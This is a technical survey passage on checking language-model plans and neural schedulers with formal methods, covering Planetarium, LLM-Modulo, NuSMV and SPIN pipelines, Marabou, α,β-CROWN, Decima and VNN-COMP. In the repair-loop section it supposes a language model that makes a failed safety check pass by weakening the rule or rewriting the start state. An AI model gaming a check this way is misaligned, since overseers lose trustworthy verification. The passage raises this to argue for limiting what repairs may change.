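*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that pairs 145,918 text descriptions with PDDL files in three toy domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. A language model receives a description and the definitions of the actions, and must write the start state and the goal. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training, and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task. The benchmark does not test safety rules.

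Marking the answers is difficult because many files can describe the same problem. For instance, if there are three blocks and the goal puts block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3, then block 3 must be on the table, even if the file omits that fact. Zuo and colleagues therefore convert each file into a graph of objects and facts, add every fact that holds in all reachable goal states, and look for a renaming of the objects that makes the two graphs identical. They prove that this test succeeds exactly when the two problems are equivalent.

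A planner could solve 94.4% of GPT-4o's files, but about 70% of all its files led to a valid plan for the wrong problem. A plan validator would have accepted all of those plans. Part of the gap between solvable and correct files exists because the language models often added object types that the domain did not define. Their scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error.

Newer language models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on about 60 Planetarium problems each. In the runs below, these three models had one worked example and up to three attempts, while GPT-4o had no example and one attempt.

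| Language model | Study | Files a planner could solve | Files equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zuo and colleagues | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Rosa and colleagues | 83.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

Without the worked example, the three newer models reached 26.7%, 93.2% and 100%. The review's figures therefore describe the language models of 2024, and its low grade for them was justified. The new results are also limited because the sample is small and the descriptions resemble the PDDL that the models should produce, while an operator's request is usually less structured.

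For problems with durations or numbers, such as a battery charge, the share of correct files is uncertain. On 60 of these problems, the system accepted between 93% and 100% of the files that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file exactly. Some mismatches are harmless, because a different file can describe the same task. No equivalence test was available for these domains, so the share of correct files could lie anywhere between the exact-match and acceptance rates.

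### Why pair a language model with a checker?

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a framework that Lee and colleagues describe as combining a language model with external critics, verifiers and human input. The argument for combining a model with a checker is that the model can interpret ordinary requests and suggest a plan for almost any task, but nothing in how it generates text guarantees that the plan works. The checker can give that guarantee, but it cannot interpret a vague request.

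Dantas and colleagues reply that verification is only as sound as its specification. A checker with the wrong formula can clear an unsafe plan, and people may trust that plan more because it passed. The two positions are compatible, because a checker catches mistakes in planning but not in translating rules into formulas. Its value therefore depends on which kind of mistake the language model makes more often.

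*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of checking plans on a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning tasks. The language model read a plan in ordinary language, along with the actions and the goal. It then either judged the plan's validity itself or wrote a formal model of the task and the formula F (goal), which the model checker NuSMV used to determine whether the plan was valid. The formal model has one variable per fact and a counter that steps through the plan. An action whose precondition fails has no effect, so an invalid plan normally fails to reach the goal.

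| Language model | Accuracy with NuSMV | No verdict from NuSMV | Accuracy when answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.06% | 34.61% | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 | 95.89% | 6.87% | 99.59% |

The accuracy figures for NuSMV exclude the cases without a verdict, which arose when the language model wrote faulty code. If these count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy falls to about 89%. The formal method also took three times as long. NuSMV is very unlikely to have caused the wrong verdicts, so most must come from the translation, which introduced more errors in this experiment than the checking removed.

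That result depends on having the language model rewrite the entire environment model for every plan. If an expert writes the actions once and other people check them, only the start state, the goal and the list of actions can go wrong each time. People can also inspect a formal model, although Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's models passed verification without fully reflecting the plan's intent. F (goal) tests only whether a plan eventually reaches its goal, so the experiment did not measure how well either method enforces a safety rule.

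### A second language model as the author of the rule

If the same language model writes the plan and the formula together, a single misreading can affect both, and the wrong plan will pass the check. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *As You Wish*, try to prevent this in a planner for farm robots. Claude Sonnet 4 receives the farmer's request in two separate sessions, and writes the mission in one and a temporal formula in the other. The two results must first agree on the number of tasks.

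A program called Spot then generates example runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5, a language model from another company, checks whether these runs match the request. If GPT-5 rejects them, the system requests a new formula. Once GPT-5 accepts them, the model checker SPIN tests the mission against the formula. If SPIN finds a violation, the system requests a new mission. The system allows ten retries in total.

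The researchers ran 14 missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 attempts succeeded. The system detected 16 conflicts and resolved 10 of them. Four missions came from farmers, and all 20 attempts at these succeeded. Two vaguely worded missions did worst, each succeeding in two of five attempts. The results include no runs without the formal check, so they do not show how many of the 63 successful attempts would have succeeded without it.

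The second author's usefulness depends on whether the two authors make the same mistakes. Suppose each misreads one request in ten. If their errors are independent, both misread the same request one time in a hundred, and the faulty mission passes only if the misreadings agree. If they always misread the same requests in the same way, one mission in ten is faulty and passes. Zuzuárregui and Carpin did not measure where their system lies between these extremes. They found that letting the two authors' sessions exchange even trivial information biased the results, so the sessions compare only the number of tasks. But both sessions use the same language model, and every component reads the same request, so they may still make the same mistakes.

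A second reader helps when only one of the two misreads the request. One mission request was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree, two per tree, or two taken between the trees. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and the next formula was correct.

Having more language models read a request does not help when the request leaves out a rule. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but no formula required the robot to stay inside the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin count a mission that begins with 300 feet of long beans, apparently this one, as a success in all five attempts. They conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission. An engineer could write "stay inside the field" once and have the checker add it to each request.

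This is awkward with their formulas, which exclude the operator G ("always"). The researchers use *co-safe* formulas, which a finite run can satisfy regardless of what happens afterward, so that Spot can produce short examples. They therefore can't use G (b > 0). The closest substitute is (b > 0) U finished, where U means "until", which requires the charge to stay above 0 until the mission ends. In the published example, the formula describes only the order of the steps, so "verified" means that the robot does what the farmer asked in the right order, which may still be unsafe.

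### What a repair loop optimizes

A repair loop stops when a file passes its checks, but a file can pass and still be wrong. Rosa and colleagues' loop tests whether the file follows PDDL's grammar and uses the domain's terms correctly, and whether a planner can find a plan that VAL accepts. A second call to a language model, the critic, then compares the file with the original text. With GPT-4.1-mini on Planetarium and no worked example, repair raised the share of accepted files from 33.3% to 50.0%, but the share of correct files rose only from 18.3% to 26.7%. In three other domains, repair raised acceptance slightly but lowered the share of files that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%. Fewer files from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 needed repair, since at least 93% of their Planetarium files were correct at the first attempt.

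Of these checks, only the critic can detect a well-formed file for the wrong task. The researchers inspected 24 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 13. It had rejected 8 of the 17 faithful files and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. Accepting every file in this small, deliberately mixed sample would have produced 17 correct decisions.

Suppose the robot's rule is G (b > 0), its charge b is 5, task C is outstanding and the checker has rejected the plan "C". The language model can make the check pass by adding a recharge before the task, by weakening the rule to G (b ≥ 0) or by writing b = 10 into the start state. Only the recharge makes the robot safer, so a system has to limit what a repair may change. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's planner treats a failed check as an error in the formula until GPT-5 has approved the formula, and as an error in the mission after that, though they acknowledge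 that GPT-5's judgement could be wrong. A stricter design would have a person approve the rule and the start state, and then allow changes only to the plan.

### Templates, reading back and example plans

*VeriPlan* (2025) presents a planning tool for everyday users that relies on templates. The user picks a sentence pattern and fills in the gaps, for example "[task] must come before [task]", and the tool produces the matching formula. The temporal operators are right because an expert wrote the pattern. According to the review by Dantas and colleagues, model checking improved plan quality and user satisfaction in a study with 12 participants. Templates cannot express rules that their designer did not foresee, and users can still enter wrong values, such as 3 instead of 6. The tool also had a slider for how strictly to enforce each rule, but users found its numbers hard to interpret.

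*U-Define*, its successor, accepts free text and replaces the slider with two categories, *hard* rules and *soft* preferences. A model checker tests the hard rules, and a language model rates how well a plan meets the soft preferences, from one to five stars. To catch wrong translations, the tool converts each hard rule's formula back into ordinary language. The user then accepts the result or deletes the rule and tries again.

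Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.12% for translating 36 hard rules into formulas. This number measures how closely the text of each formula matches a version written by one of the researchers, not how many formulas are correct. Changing G(b>0) to F(b>0) alters only one character in six, so the similarity is still 83%, but the rule now requires the charge to be above 0 at some point instead of always. Using a longer name for the same event lowers the score without changing the meaning. The researchers also examined the errors by hand and found no wrong temporal operators, but four formulas lacked a logical connective such as "and", and 13 contained wrong names.

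A wrong name matters if it makes the formula and the plan use different names for the same event. A rule that forbids "start_C" below 6 units has no effect on a plan that calls that event "run_C". The error can also be in the plan. In one recipe, the tool recorded dicing tomatoes as mixing instead of chopping, so a rule about chopping would not have applied to that step. Lee and colleagues suggest taking the names in the formulas from the plan.

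Twelve everyday users tried *U-Define* with both hard rules and soft preferences, with only one of the two, and with neither. They rated the full version more useful and satisfying than the one with neither, but not significantly better than the one with only soft preferences. Half of them were frustrated when the tool misinterpreted a hard rule or missed a violation, even though they could review its translations of their rules. One called a rule that the tool kept missing "a deal breaker". Each check took about three minutes, which discouraged people from revising their rules. In a second study with six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, five found the tool useful.

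A further weakness of reading back is that a language model may turn G (start → b ≥ 3) into "the robot never starts a task on low charge", which repeats the operator's own sentence and hides the choice of 3. A fixed program that prints "fewer than 3 units" avoids this. Other systems in the review ask the user about ambiguous wording before writing the formula. This would at least raise the question of what "low" means, though errors persist with new or ambiguous requirements.

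*Example plans* show the operator what the rule permits. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's planner can present Spot's example runs to a person instead of GPT-5. For the robot, the three methods would produce something like this:

| Method | What the operator sees | What exposes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Template | "Never start a task below [3] units" | Remembering that task C uses 5 |
| Reading back | "The robot never starts a task with fewer than 3 units" | Remembering that task C uses 5 |
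| Example plan | "Charge 5, run C, charge 0" | Seeing the 0 |

The example works only if it includes the consequences. Spot builds its runs from the formula alone, so it could show the robot starting C at 5 units without showing the battery running out. To show that, the system has to replay the run in the environment model. It also has to choose runs that show where the good and bad rules differ, such as those that start just above the threshold. A run of "A, C, charge, B" from a full battery looks fine under both rules.

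Records of past operation provide further tests, since a good rule should reject the plans that led to accidents and accept the routine ones. Examples can also reveal a missing rule. For example, an operator who sees the robot finish a task far from its charger with 1 unit left may remember that the drive back takes 2.

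## Proving facts about a single decision of a neural scheduler

A single-step guarantee covers one decision of the network for a whole set of inputs, which can be infinite, whereas a plan validator has to check every new plan. To prove the guarantee, a verifier translates the network's weights into a mathematical problem and solves it.

### The query

Marzari and colleagues' survey describes the problem with a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. A counterexample is an input x in X for which f(x) lies in Y. The property holds if there is no counterexample.

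Suppose we want to prove that the robot never starts task C when the task would use up its charge. X contains the states in which C is outstanding and the charge *b* is between 0 and 5. Y contains the outputs in which "run C" has the highest score. In the robot's network, task C scores 3 and charging scores 4h, where h = ReLU(5 − b). Charging therefore scores 0 at b = 5, so the known flaw there is a counterexample.

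The engineer also has to restrict *b* to values that can occur. If *b* can be any real number, the solver may return b = 4.5, where charging scores 2 and task C scores 3. This counterexample is useless because the robot's charge is always a whole number. Once the engineer adds that constraint, 5 is the only counterexample left.

### Turning a ReLU into constraints

A linear programming solver can quickly decide whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. The weighted sums in a network are linear, but the ReLUs are not. Suppose a neuron computes y = ReLU(x), and x is known to lie between *l* and *u*. If *l* is at least 0, then y = x, and if *u* is at most 0, then y = 0. The difficult case is a negative *l* and a positive *u*. It requires an extra variable *d*, which is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

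- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·d
- y ≤ x − l(1 − d)

If d = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ x, so y = x, and x is at least 0 because y is. If d = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and x is at most 0. The variable *d* indicates whether the neuron is on or off. In the robot's network, the charge b ranges from 0 to 10, so x = 5 − b lies between −5 and 5, and the last two constraints are h ≤ 5d and h ≤ 5 − b + 5(1 − d).

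A *mixed-integer linear programming* solver handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It first lets each *d* take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem. If this easier problem has no solution, there is no counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a *d* with a fractional value, sets it to 0 and 1 separately, and repeats the process for each case. Narrow limits *l* and *u* speed up the search because they leave fewer false solutions to rule out.

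An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) combines a search over logical cases with a procedure for linear arithmetic. The search sets each neuron to on or off, and the arithmetic procedure checks whether the resulting inequalities have a solution. If a few of these choices contradict each other, the solver can skip every combination that contains them.

Marabou, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), is a verifier of this type. It looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints and minimizes the total amount by which they violate the ReLU constraints. A total of 0 means that it has found a counterexample. Marabou can also pass the problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver that is faster on some queries. After a proof, Marabou can write a certificate that lists the cases it considered and, for each one, a combination of constraints that leads to a contradiction.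 A separate program can check the certificate, much as VeriPB checks the logs of optimization solvers. As of 2024, Marabou could not yet produce certificates in its parallel mode.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

A verifier can also calculate limits on the network's output without searching for a counterexample. Suppose another network for the robot gives running a task the score h₁ = ReLU(b − 4) and charging the score h₂ = ReLU(6 − b). We want to prove that h₁ + h₂ is at least 1 for every charge b from 0 to 10, which would mean that at least one action always scores 0.5 or more.

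*Bound propagation* starts with the limits on the input and computes limits on each layer's outputs in turn. The simplest version uses intervals. Since *b* lies between 0 and 10, b − 4 lies between −4 and 6, so h₁ lies between 0 and 6. h₂ has the same bounds. This shows only that the sum is at least 0, which is too weak. The two neurons can't both be 0, because h₁ = 0 requires a charge of at most 4 and h₂ = 0 requires a charge of at least 6, but the interval method misses this because it bounds each neuron separately.

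*Branch and bound* splits the problem into smaller pieces and calculates new limits for each. Here, one split at b = 5 is enough:

- If *b* is between 0 and 5, then 6 − b is at least 1, so h₂ ≥ 1.
- If *b* is between 5 and 10, then b − 4 is at least 1, so h₁ ≥ 1.

The sum is at least 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

The sum's true minimum is 2, which it reaches at every charge between 4 and 6. Intervals cannot prove this, however many times we split the range. On a piece from a to c between 4 and 6, they give a lower limit of (a − 4) + (6 − c) = 2 − (c − a), which is always below 2.

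Linear bounds succeed without a split because they keep *b* in the formula. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least αx, so h₁ + h₂ ≥ α(b − 4) + α(6 − b) = 2α. This lower bound rises from a useless 0 at α = 0 to the exact minimum of 2 at α = 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find good slopes, combines these bounds with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors.

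Linear bounds can be loose too. The best straight line above h₁ on this range is 0.6b, which equals 2.4 at b = 4, although h₁ is 0 there. Such gaps add up over many layers, so large networks usually need splits as well. Splitting the input works well if there are few inputs. Otherwise the verifier can split on whether a neuron is on or off. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, only a linear problem remains, so this search always ends with a verdict. However, *k* undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

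### Why the worst case is hard

The query is NP-complete for ReLU networks whose input and output conditions are linear. A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence can confirm a "yes" answer quickly. Here, the evidence is a list of which neurons are on, because a linear programming solver can use that list to find the counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. Marzari and colleagues credit the proof of hardness to Katz and colleagues (2017).

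Turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network shows why the problem is hard. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) is 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add up one such term per clause, and the sum can be 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. To exclude fractions such as 0.5, we also require x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 for each variable, which in the range from 0 to 1 holds only at 0 and 1. A program that answers every query about ReLU networks can therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

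*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test networks that encode such puzzles, with 2 to 100 variables each. The correct verdicts are known in advance, so the networks can reveal bugs in the verifiers.

A given network can be easy to verify even though the general problem is NP-complete. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, but all except 20 stay on or stay off throughout X. Then there are at most 2²⁰ cases, or about a million, and most verifiers would need to check only a few of them. A network's size is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a program, Relusplitter, that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that can switch.

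How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. The competition report gives results for two image classifiers with the same architecture, each trained and tested for a different size of pixel change. α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 14.33% of 10,000 queries with the smaller changes, but on only 1.32% with changes four times as large.

### The Decima job scheduler

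Decima, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (2022), Wu, Barrett and colleagues built a tool called vegas to verify Decima. As far as they knew, it was the first verification tool for this kind of scheduler.

Each job consists of stages, some of which need the results of others. Decima is a *graph neural network*, which means that it passes information along the connections between stages. It calculates a list of numbers eᵢ, called an embedding, for each stage *i*:

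eᵢ = g(Σⱼ f(eⱼ)) + xᵢ

Here xᵢ holds the stage's own data, including the number of its tasks and their total duration. The sum runs over the neighbouring stages *j*, and f and g are small neural networks. Another network scores each stage that is ready to run, using the stage's embedding and a summary of all jobs. The ready stage with the highest score runs next.

For a fixed set of jobs, vegas writes out all these steps as one ordinary network. This network has 140 layers, counting weighted sums and activation functions separately, whereas most verifiers at the time were designed for networks with fewer than 20. It has a median of 5,845 activations for five jobs and 10,997 for ten. Decima uses "leaky" ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. A leaky ReLU still consists of two straight pieces, so constraints similar to those for an ordinary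 ReLU can describe it.

### Can users gain by exaggerating?

The main property Wu and colleagues checked is *strategy-proofness*, which means users cannot gain by misstating what their jobs need. Without it, a user could push a job ahead of everyone else's by entering false numbers.

Let job *a* be a job that Decima does not currently choose. For each ready stage *i* of this job, let dᵢ be the true total duration of its tasks and tᵢ their true number. The user instead reports dᵢ′ and tᵢ′, and pᵢ′ is the score that results. The property has the form "if the false report stays within certain limits, job *a* is still not chosen":

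- **If**, for every ready stage *i* of job *a*, dᵢ ≤ dᵢ′ ≤ 20dᵢ, tᵢ ≤ tᵢ′ ≤ 20tᵢ and dᵢ′/tᵢ′ ≥ dᵢ/tᵢ,
- **then**, for every ready stage *i* of job *a*, some ready stage *j* of another job has pⱼ′ ≥ pᵢ′.

The user can exaggerate the total duration and the number of tasks by a factor of up to 20, but cannot report a shorter average task duration. The condition on the average, dᵢ′/tᵢ′ ≥ dᵢ/tᵢ, is equivalent to the linear inequality tᵢdᵢ′ ≥ dᵢtᵢ′ because dᵢ and tᵢ are known numbers.

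The formula covers only exaggeration, so the proofs do not rule out a user gaining by understating the work. That gain could be larger, because a scheduler trained to finish jobs quickly may favour short ones.

Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases. They ran Decima on simulated workloads until a third of the stages had been scheduled, and kept the cases where the two highest-ranked jobs had similar scores. The second-ranked job served as job *a*. This produced 298 queries, 66 with five jobs and 232 with ten. Each query had a time limit of one hour on 32 processor threads.

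### How vegas searches for a proof

The tool first calculates linear bounds from the input to the output, then works backwards from the assumption that the property fails. In the earlier example, this proves the property without splitting anything. Suppose h₁ + h₂ were below 1. Neither number can be negative, so both would be below 1. But h₁ < 1 requires b < 5, and h₂ < 1 requires b > 5. No charge meets both conditions, so the property holds.

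In a deep network, vegas uses linear programming to narrow the range of each neuron in this way, starting at the output. It then repeats the forward calculation with the narrower ranges. Once a round fails to settle whether any more neurons are on or off, Gurobi solves the remaining problem with a mixed-integer encoding.

| Method, with Gurobi for unresolved queries | Solved with 5 jobs (of 66) | Solved with 10 jobs (of 232) |
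|---|---|---|
| Forward bounds only (baseline) | 26 | 207 |
| One backward pass | 46 | 224 |
| Repeated backward passes | 49 | 226 |

The baseline is equivalent to the best exact configuration of ERAN, an existing verifier. Repeating the backward pass solved five more queries than a single pass, but raised the average time for a solved ten-job query from 206 to 324 seconds. The best method solved 97% of the ten-job queries but 74% of the five-job queries, even though the ten-job networks are larger.

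Bounds alone were much less successful. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues limited exaggeration to a factor of 8 and did not use Gurobi. Forward bounds solved none of the 298 queries and repeated backward passes solved 119, so most queries still needed an exact search.

Another technique saves time when job *a* has many ready stages. Normally, the verifier has to prove separately that each one cannot be selected. Since the same final network scores every stage, vegas can enclose all their embeddings in one box and try to prove the property for the whole box. If this fails, it takes one stage out, checks it separately and tries again with a smaller box. On the 66 ten-job queries with at least four such stages, the technique cut the total running time by about half. The tool solved all 66 with or without it.

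Wu and colleagues state that vegas proved the property for 257 of the 298 queries, disproved it for 20 and left 28 unknown. These numbers add up to 305, and the paper's results table leaves 23 queries unsolved, so the exact split is uncertain. The main conclusion, that Decima is not always strategy-proof, requires only one valid counterexample. The share of violations is a poor guide to how often they occur in normal operation, because the researchers selected moments when a small change in scores could alter the decision.

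### Why each proof holds for one job graph

The Decima proofs establish *local properties*, which concern inputs near a given example, rather than *global properties*, which concern every input the system could receive. Each proof fixes a set of jobs and the connections between their stages, and only the durations and task numbers in job *a* vary. If another job arrives, or a stage needs the result of one more stage, the 140-layer network changes and the old proof no longer applies.

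Wu and colleagues describe two ways to prove more. First, for a fixed graph, a verifier could let the true data vary as well. It would then have to compare Decima's decisions on the true data and the false report, which requires two copies of the network and doubles the size of the problem. Second, a verifier could cover every graph up to a certain size by checking each one separately, since there are finitely many. However, ten stages can depend on one another in about 1.2 trillion structurally different ways, so checking them all at one second per graph would take about 37,000 years.

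For graphs of unlimited size, there may be no verification method that always works. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) cites a result by Sälzer and Lange that verification is *undecidable* for graph networks if a node can have any number of neighbours. This means that no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Verification becomes decidable if the number of neighbours has a fixed limit.

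*Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proves that verification is also undecidable for ReLU graph networks with a *global readout*, a step that combines information from all nodes. For directed graphs, the proof relies on the fact that no program can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. A graph can represent any whole number by its count of marked nodes, because there is no limit on the graph's size. Decima's summary of all jobs is a global readout. The theorem rules out a general verification method for all such networks and all graphs, but questions about Decima itself may still be answerable.

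Storing numbers with a fixed number of bits, as computers do, makes the problem decidable but still very hard. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) places the problem for these networks in the same class as the hard controllability problems for schedules. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) shows that adding a global readout makes the problem (co)NEXPTIME-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. These results don't affect the proofs for individual job graphs, because a fixed graph always gives an ordinary network of finite size.

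### Several decisions in a row

A false report that doesn't help a job immediately may still help it a few decisions later. The multi-step mode of vegas checks for this by listing every sequence of decisions that Decima could produce from the permitted inputs and checking whether job *a* appears earlier than it should in any of them. Wu and colleagues looked five decisions ahead, limited exaggeration to a factor of 10 and assumed that no new jobs would arrive.

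Scheduling a stage usually changes only one job, so vegas recalculates the embeddings for that job and reuses the rest, instead of adding a full copy of the network for every decision. On 55 test cases with a two-hour limit, the method that adds full copies failed to finish 15. Reusing embeddings let vegas finish all of them in 1,129 seconds on average.

An even faster version took 350 seconds, but it ignored what earlier decisions reveal about the input. For example, if Decima chose a certain stage first, that choice rules out some of the possible false reports. Without this information, the tool also follows sequences that can never happen. In one case it explored 203 sequences although only two were possible.

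Impossible sequences affected 30 of the 55 cases. In those 30 cases, the fast version proved strategy-proofness in 19 and could not confirm any violation. The exact version proved it in 22 and found real violations in the other eight.

### Networks that dispatch power

Power companies regularly decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any lines. This is the *optimal power flow* problem. A neural network can approximate the solutions much faster than an optimizer can calculate them, but its answers may violate the grid's physical limits.

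When the size of a violation matters as well as whether one exists, the verifier looks for the input that causes the largest violation. Suppose a network sets a generator's output to 0.5D + ReLU(D − 80) megawatts for a demand D between 0 and 100, and the generator's limit is 60 megawatts. If the highest demand in the test data is 85, the output never exceeds 47.5 in the tests, and the network looks safe. But at a demand of 100, the output is 70, which is 10 megawatts over the limit. A mixed-integer solver finds this case by maximizing the output under the ReLU constraints.

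*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) applied this method to trained neural networks. The networks performed satisfactorily on average on test data, but their worst violations of generator and line limits could be substantial. In 24 of 35 evaluations, the worst line violation was on a line directly connected to the slack bus, the point in the grid whose generator makes up any difference between supply and demand. Engineers can use this kind of result to decide where to look for the problem. The method also calculates how far a neural network's answer can be from the optimal one and how much more it can cost.

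*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) later used verification during training, adding a penalty for the worst violation that linear bounds allow. This reduced worst-case violations by a factor of 10 to 100 with limited loss of accuracy. The paper covers grids with up to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Linear bounds give only an upper limit on the worst violation, while the exact method of 2020 finds its actual size, so the true violations may be smaller than the 2025 figures. The reported violations did not fall to 0. The method does not yet cover limits on how quickly a generator can change its output, which connect one decision to the next.

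The verification competition also includes a benchmark on power grids, with 69 queries about power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltages. Each query considers loads close to one with a known valid solution, so these are local properties. The equations for alternating current contain sines and cosines, which the competition's original specification format could not express. The benchmark's developers therefore attached the equations to the neural network as additional layers, and the verifier has to handle both the network and the equations.

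### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The Decima results date from 2022, and verifiers have changed considerably since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won again. The table shows results from the 2026 competition's main track, which had 3,373 queries.

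| Tool | Rank in 2026 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

The winner solved 94% of the queries. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then calculates linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%, so nearly half of the queries did not need advanced methods. The organizers also included queries on which α,β-CROWN had previously run out of time. These came from a set of 60,000 queries about image classifiers, of which α,β-CROWN could not finish 2,994 within 1,000 seconds each.

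None of the 30 benchmarks in the two tracks is a job scheduler, so we cannot infer from the competition how quickly today's tools could solve the Decima queries. A new version of the specification format, released in 2026, should make such tests easier because it can express properties that involve several runs of the same network, as a global version of strategy-proofness does. Some of the new benchmarks already use this feature.

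The competition also showed that verifiers make mistakes. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. Rounding errors can also change the verdict in borderline cases, as a later section discusses.

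The organizers check a counterexample by running the network on the input, but a wrong "safe" verdict can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark therefore contains hidden counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find.

Certificates like Marabou's would expose such mistakes. They matter more as AI systems begin to write verifiers. Vibecheck's developers, for example, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second and none of its answers were marked incorrect, but that does not prove its code is sound. Ladner and colleagues name certificates for all "safe" verdicts as a long-term goal, but the 2026 competition did not require them.

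## Model checking every run that a learned policy can produce

A policy can pass a check on each of its decisions and still fail over a whole run. For example, the robot might need 2 units of charge to drive to its charger. Running task B from 5 units leaves it with 1, which satisfies the rule "never start a task that would use up the charge". The next decision, to charge, also satisfies the rule, but the robot runs out of power on the way to the charger.

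To foresee this, an engineer has to work out where each decision leads. Model checking automates this by following the policy through the environment model and testing the safety rule in every state that a run can reach.

### Building the policy-restricted state space

If the environment model has finitely many states, a program can build the policy-restricted state space as follows:

1. Put all permitted start states on a list.
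2. Take a state from the list and query the policy for its action there.
3. Use the environment model to compute every state that this action can lead to.
4. Add any new states to the list, and record which state each one came from.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list contains no unprocessed states.

If the program reaches an unsafe state, it can use the records from step 4 to trace a path back to a start state, and this path is the counterexample. If the program finishes without reaching an unsafe state, the policy is safe, because the program has followed every transition that can occur in a run.

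For the robot with a full battery and all three tasks outstanding, the program finds the six states in the first section's table, all of them safe. It does not need to check the other 82. If the robot starts with 5 units instead, the program finds the known violation after one query.

The proof therefore holds only for the start condition that the engineer entered. With all three tasks outstanding, the policy is safe from every charge between 1 and 10 except 5. To find how far the start condition can be relaxed, an engineer can test ranges of the form "from c to 10". Widening a range can only add violations, so a binary search quickly finds the widest safe one. That range runs from 6 to 10 and leads to 31 reachable states. The search misses the safe charges from 1 to 4, because any range that includes them also includes 5.

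An operator who restarts the robot halfway through a shift may unknowingly start it outside the range the proof covers. The control software can prevent this by checking the start condition before each run, which for the robot means reading the battery level once.

### Adding chance

Suppose task B uses 4 units with probability 0.9 and 5 units with probability 0.1. The robot starts with a full battery, runs C, and has 5 units left. It then runs B, which either leaves 1 unit or empties the battery, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0.1.

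Once the policy is fixed, the model is a *Markov chain*, in which each state has a probability for every possible next state. Let p(s) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state. For all other states,

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. A model checker solves these equations together. For the robot with 5 units and tasks A and B left, the equation gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

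A robot that starts with 6 to 9 units avoids this risk, because task C leaves it with less than 5 and it recharges before running B. Starting with a full battery is therefore more dangerous than starting with 9 units, which few people would guess from reading the policy.

The probability of a flat battery also depends on the length of the run. If the robot gets a full battery and the same three tasks every morning, the equation becomes p = 0.1 + 0.9p. This gives p = 1, so the battery is certain to go flat eventually. Over one week, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A specification with a probability limit therefore usually needs a time limit as well.

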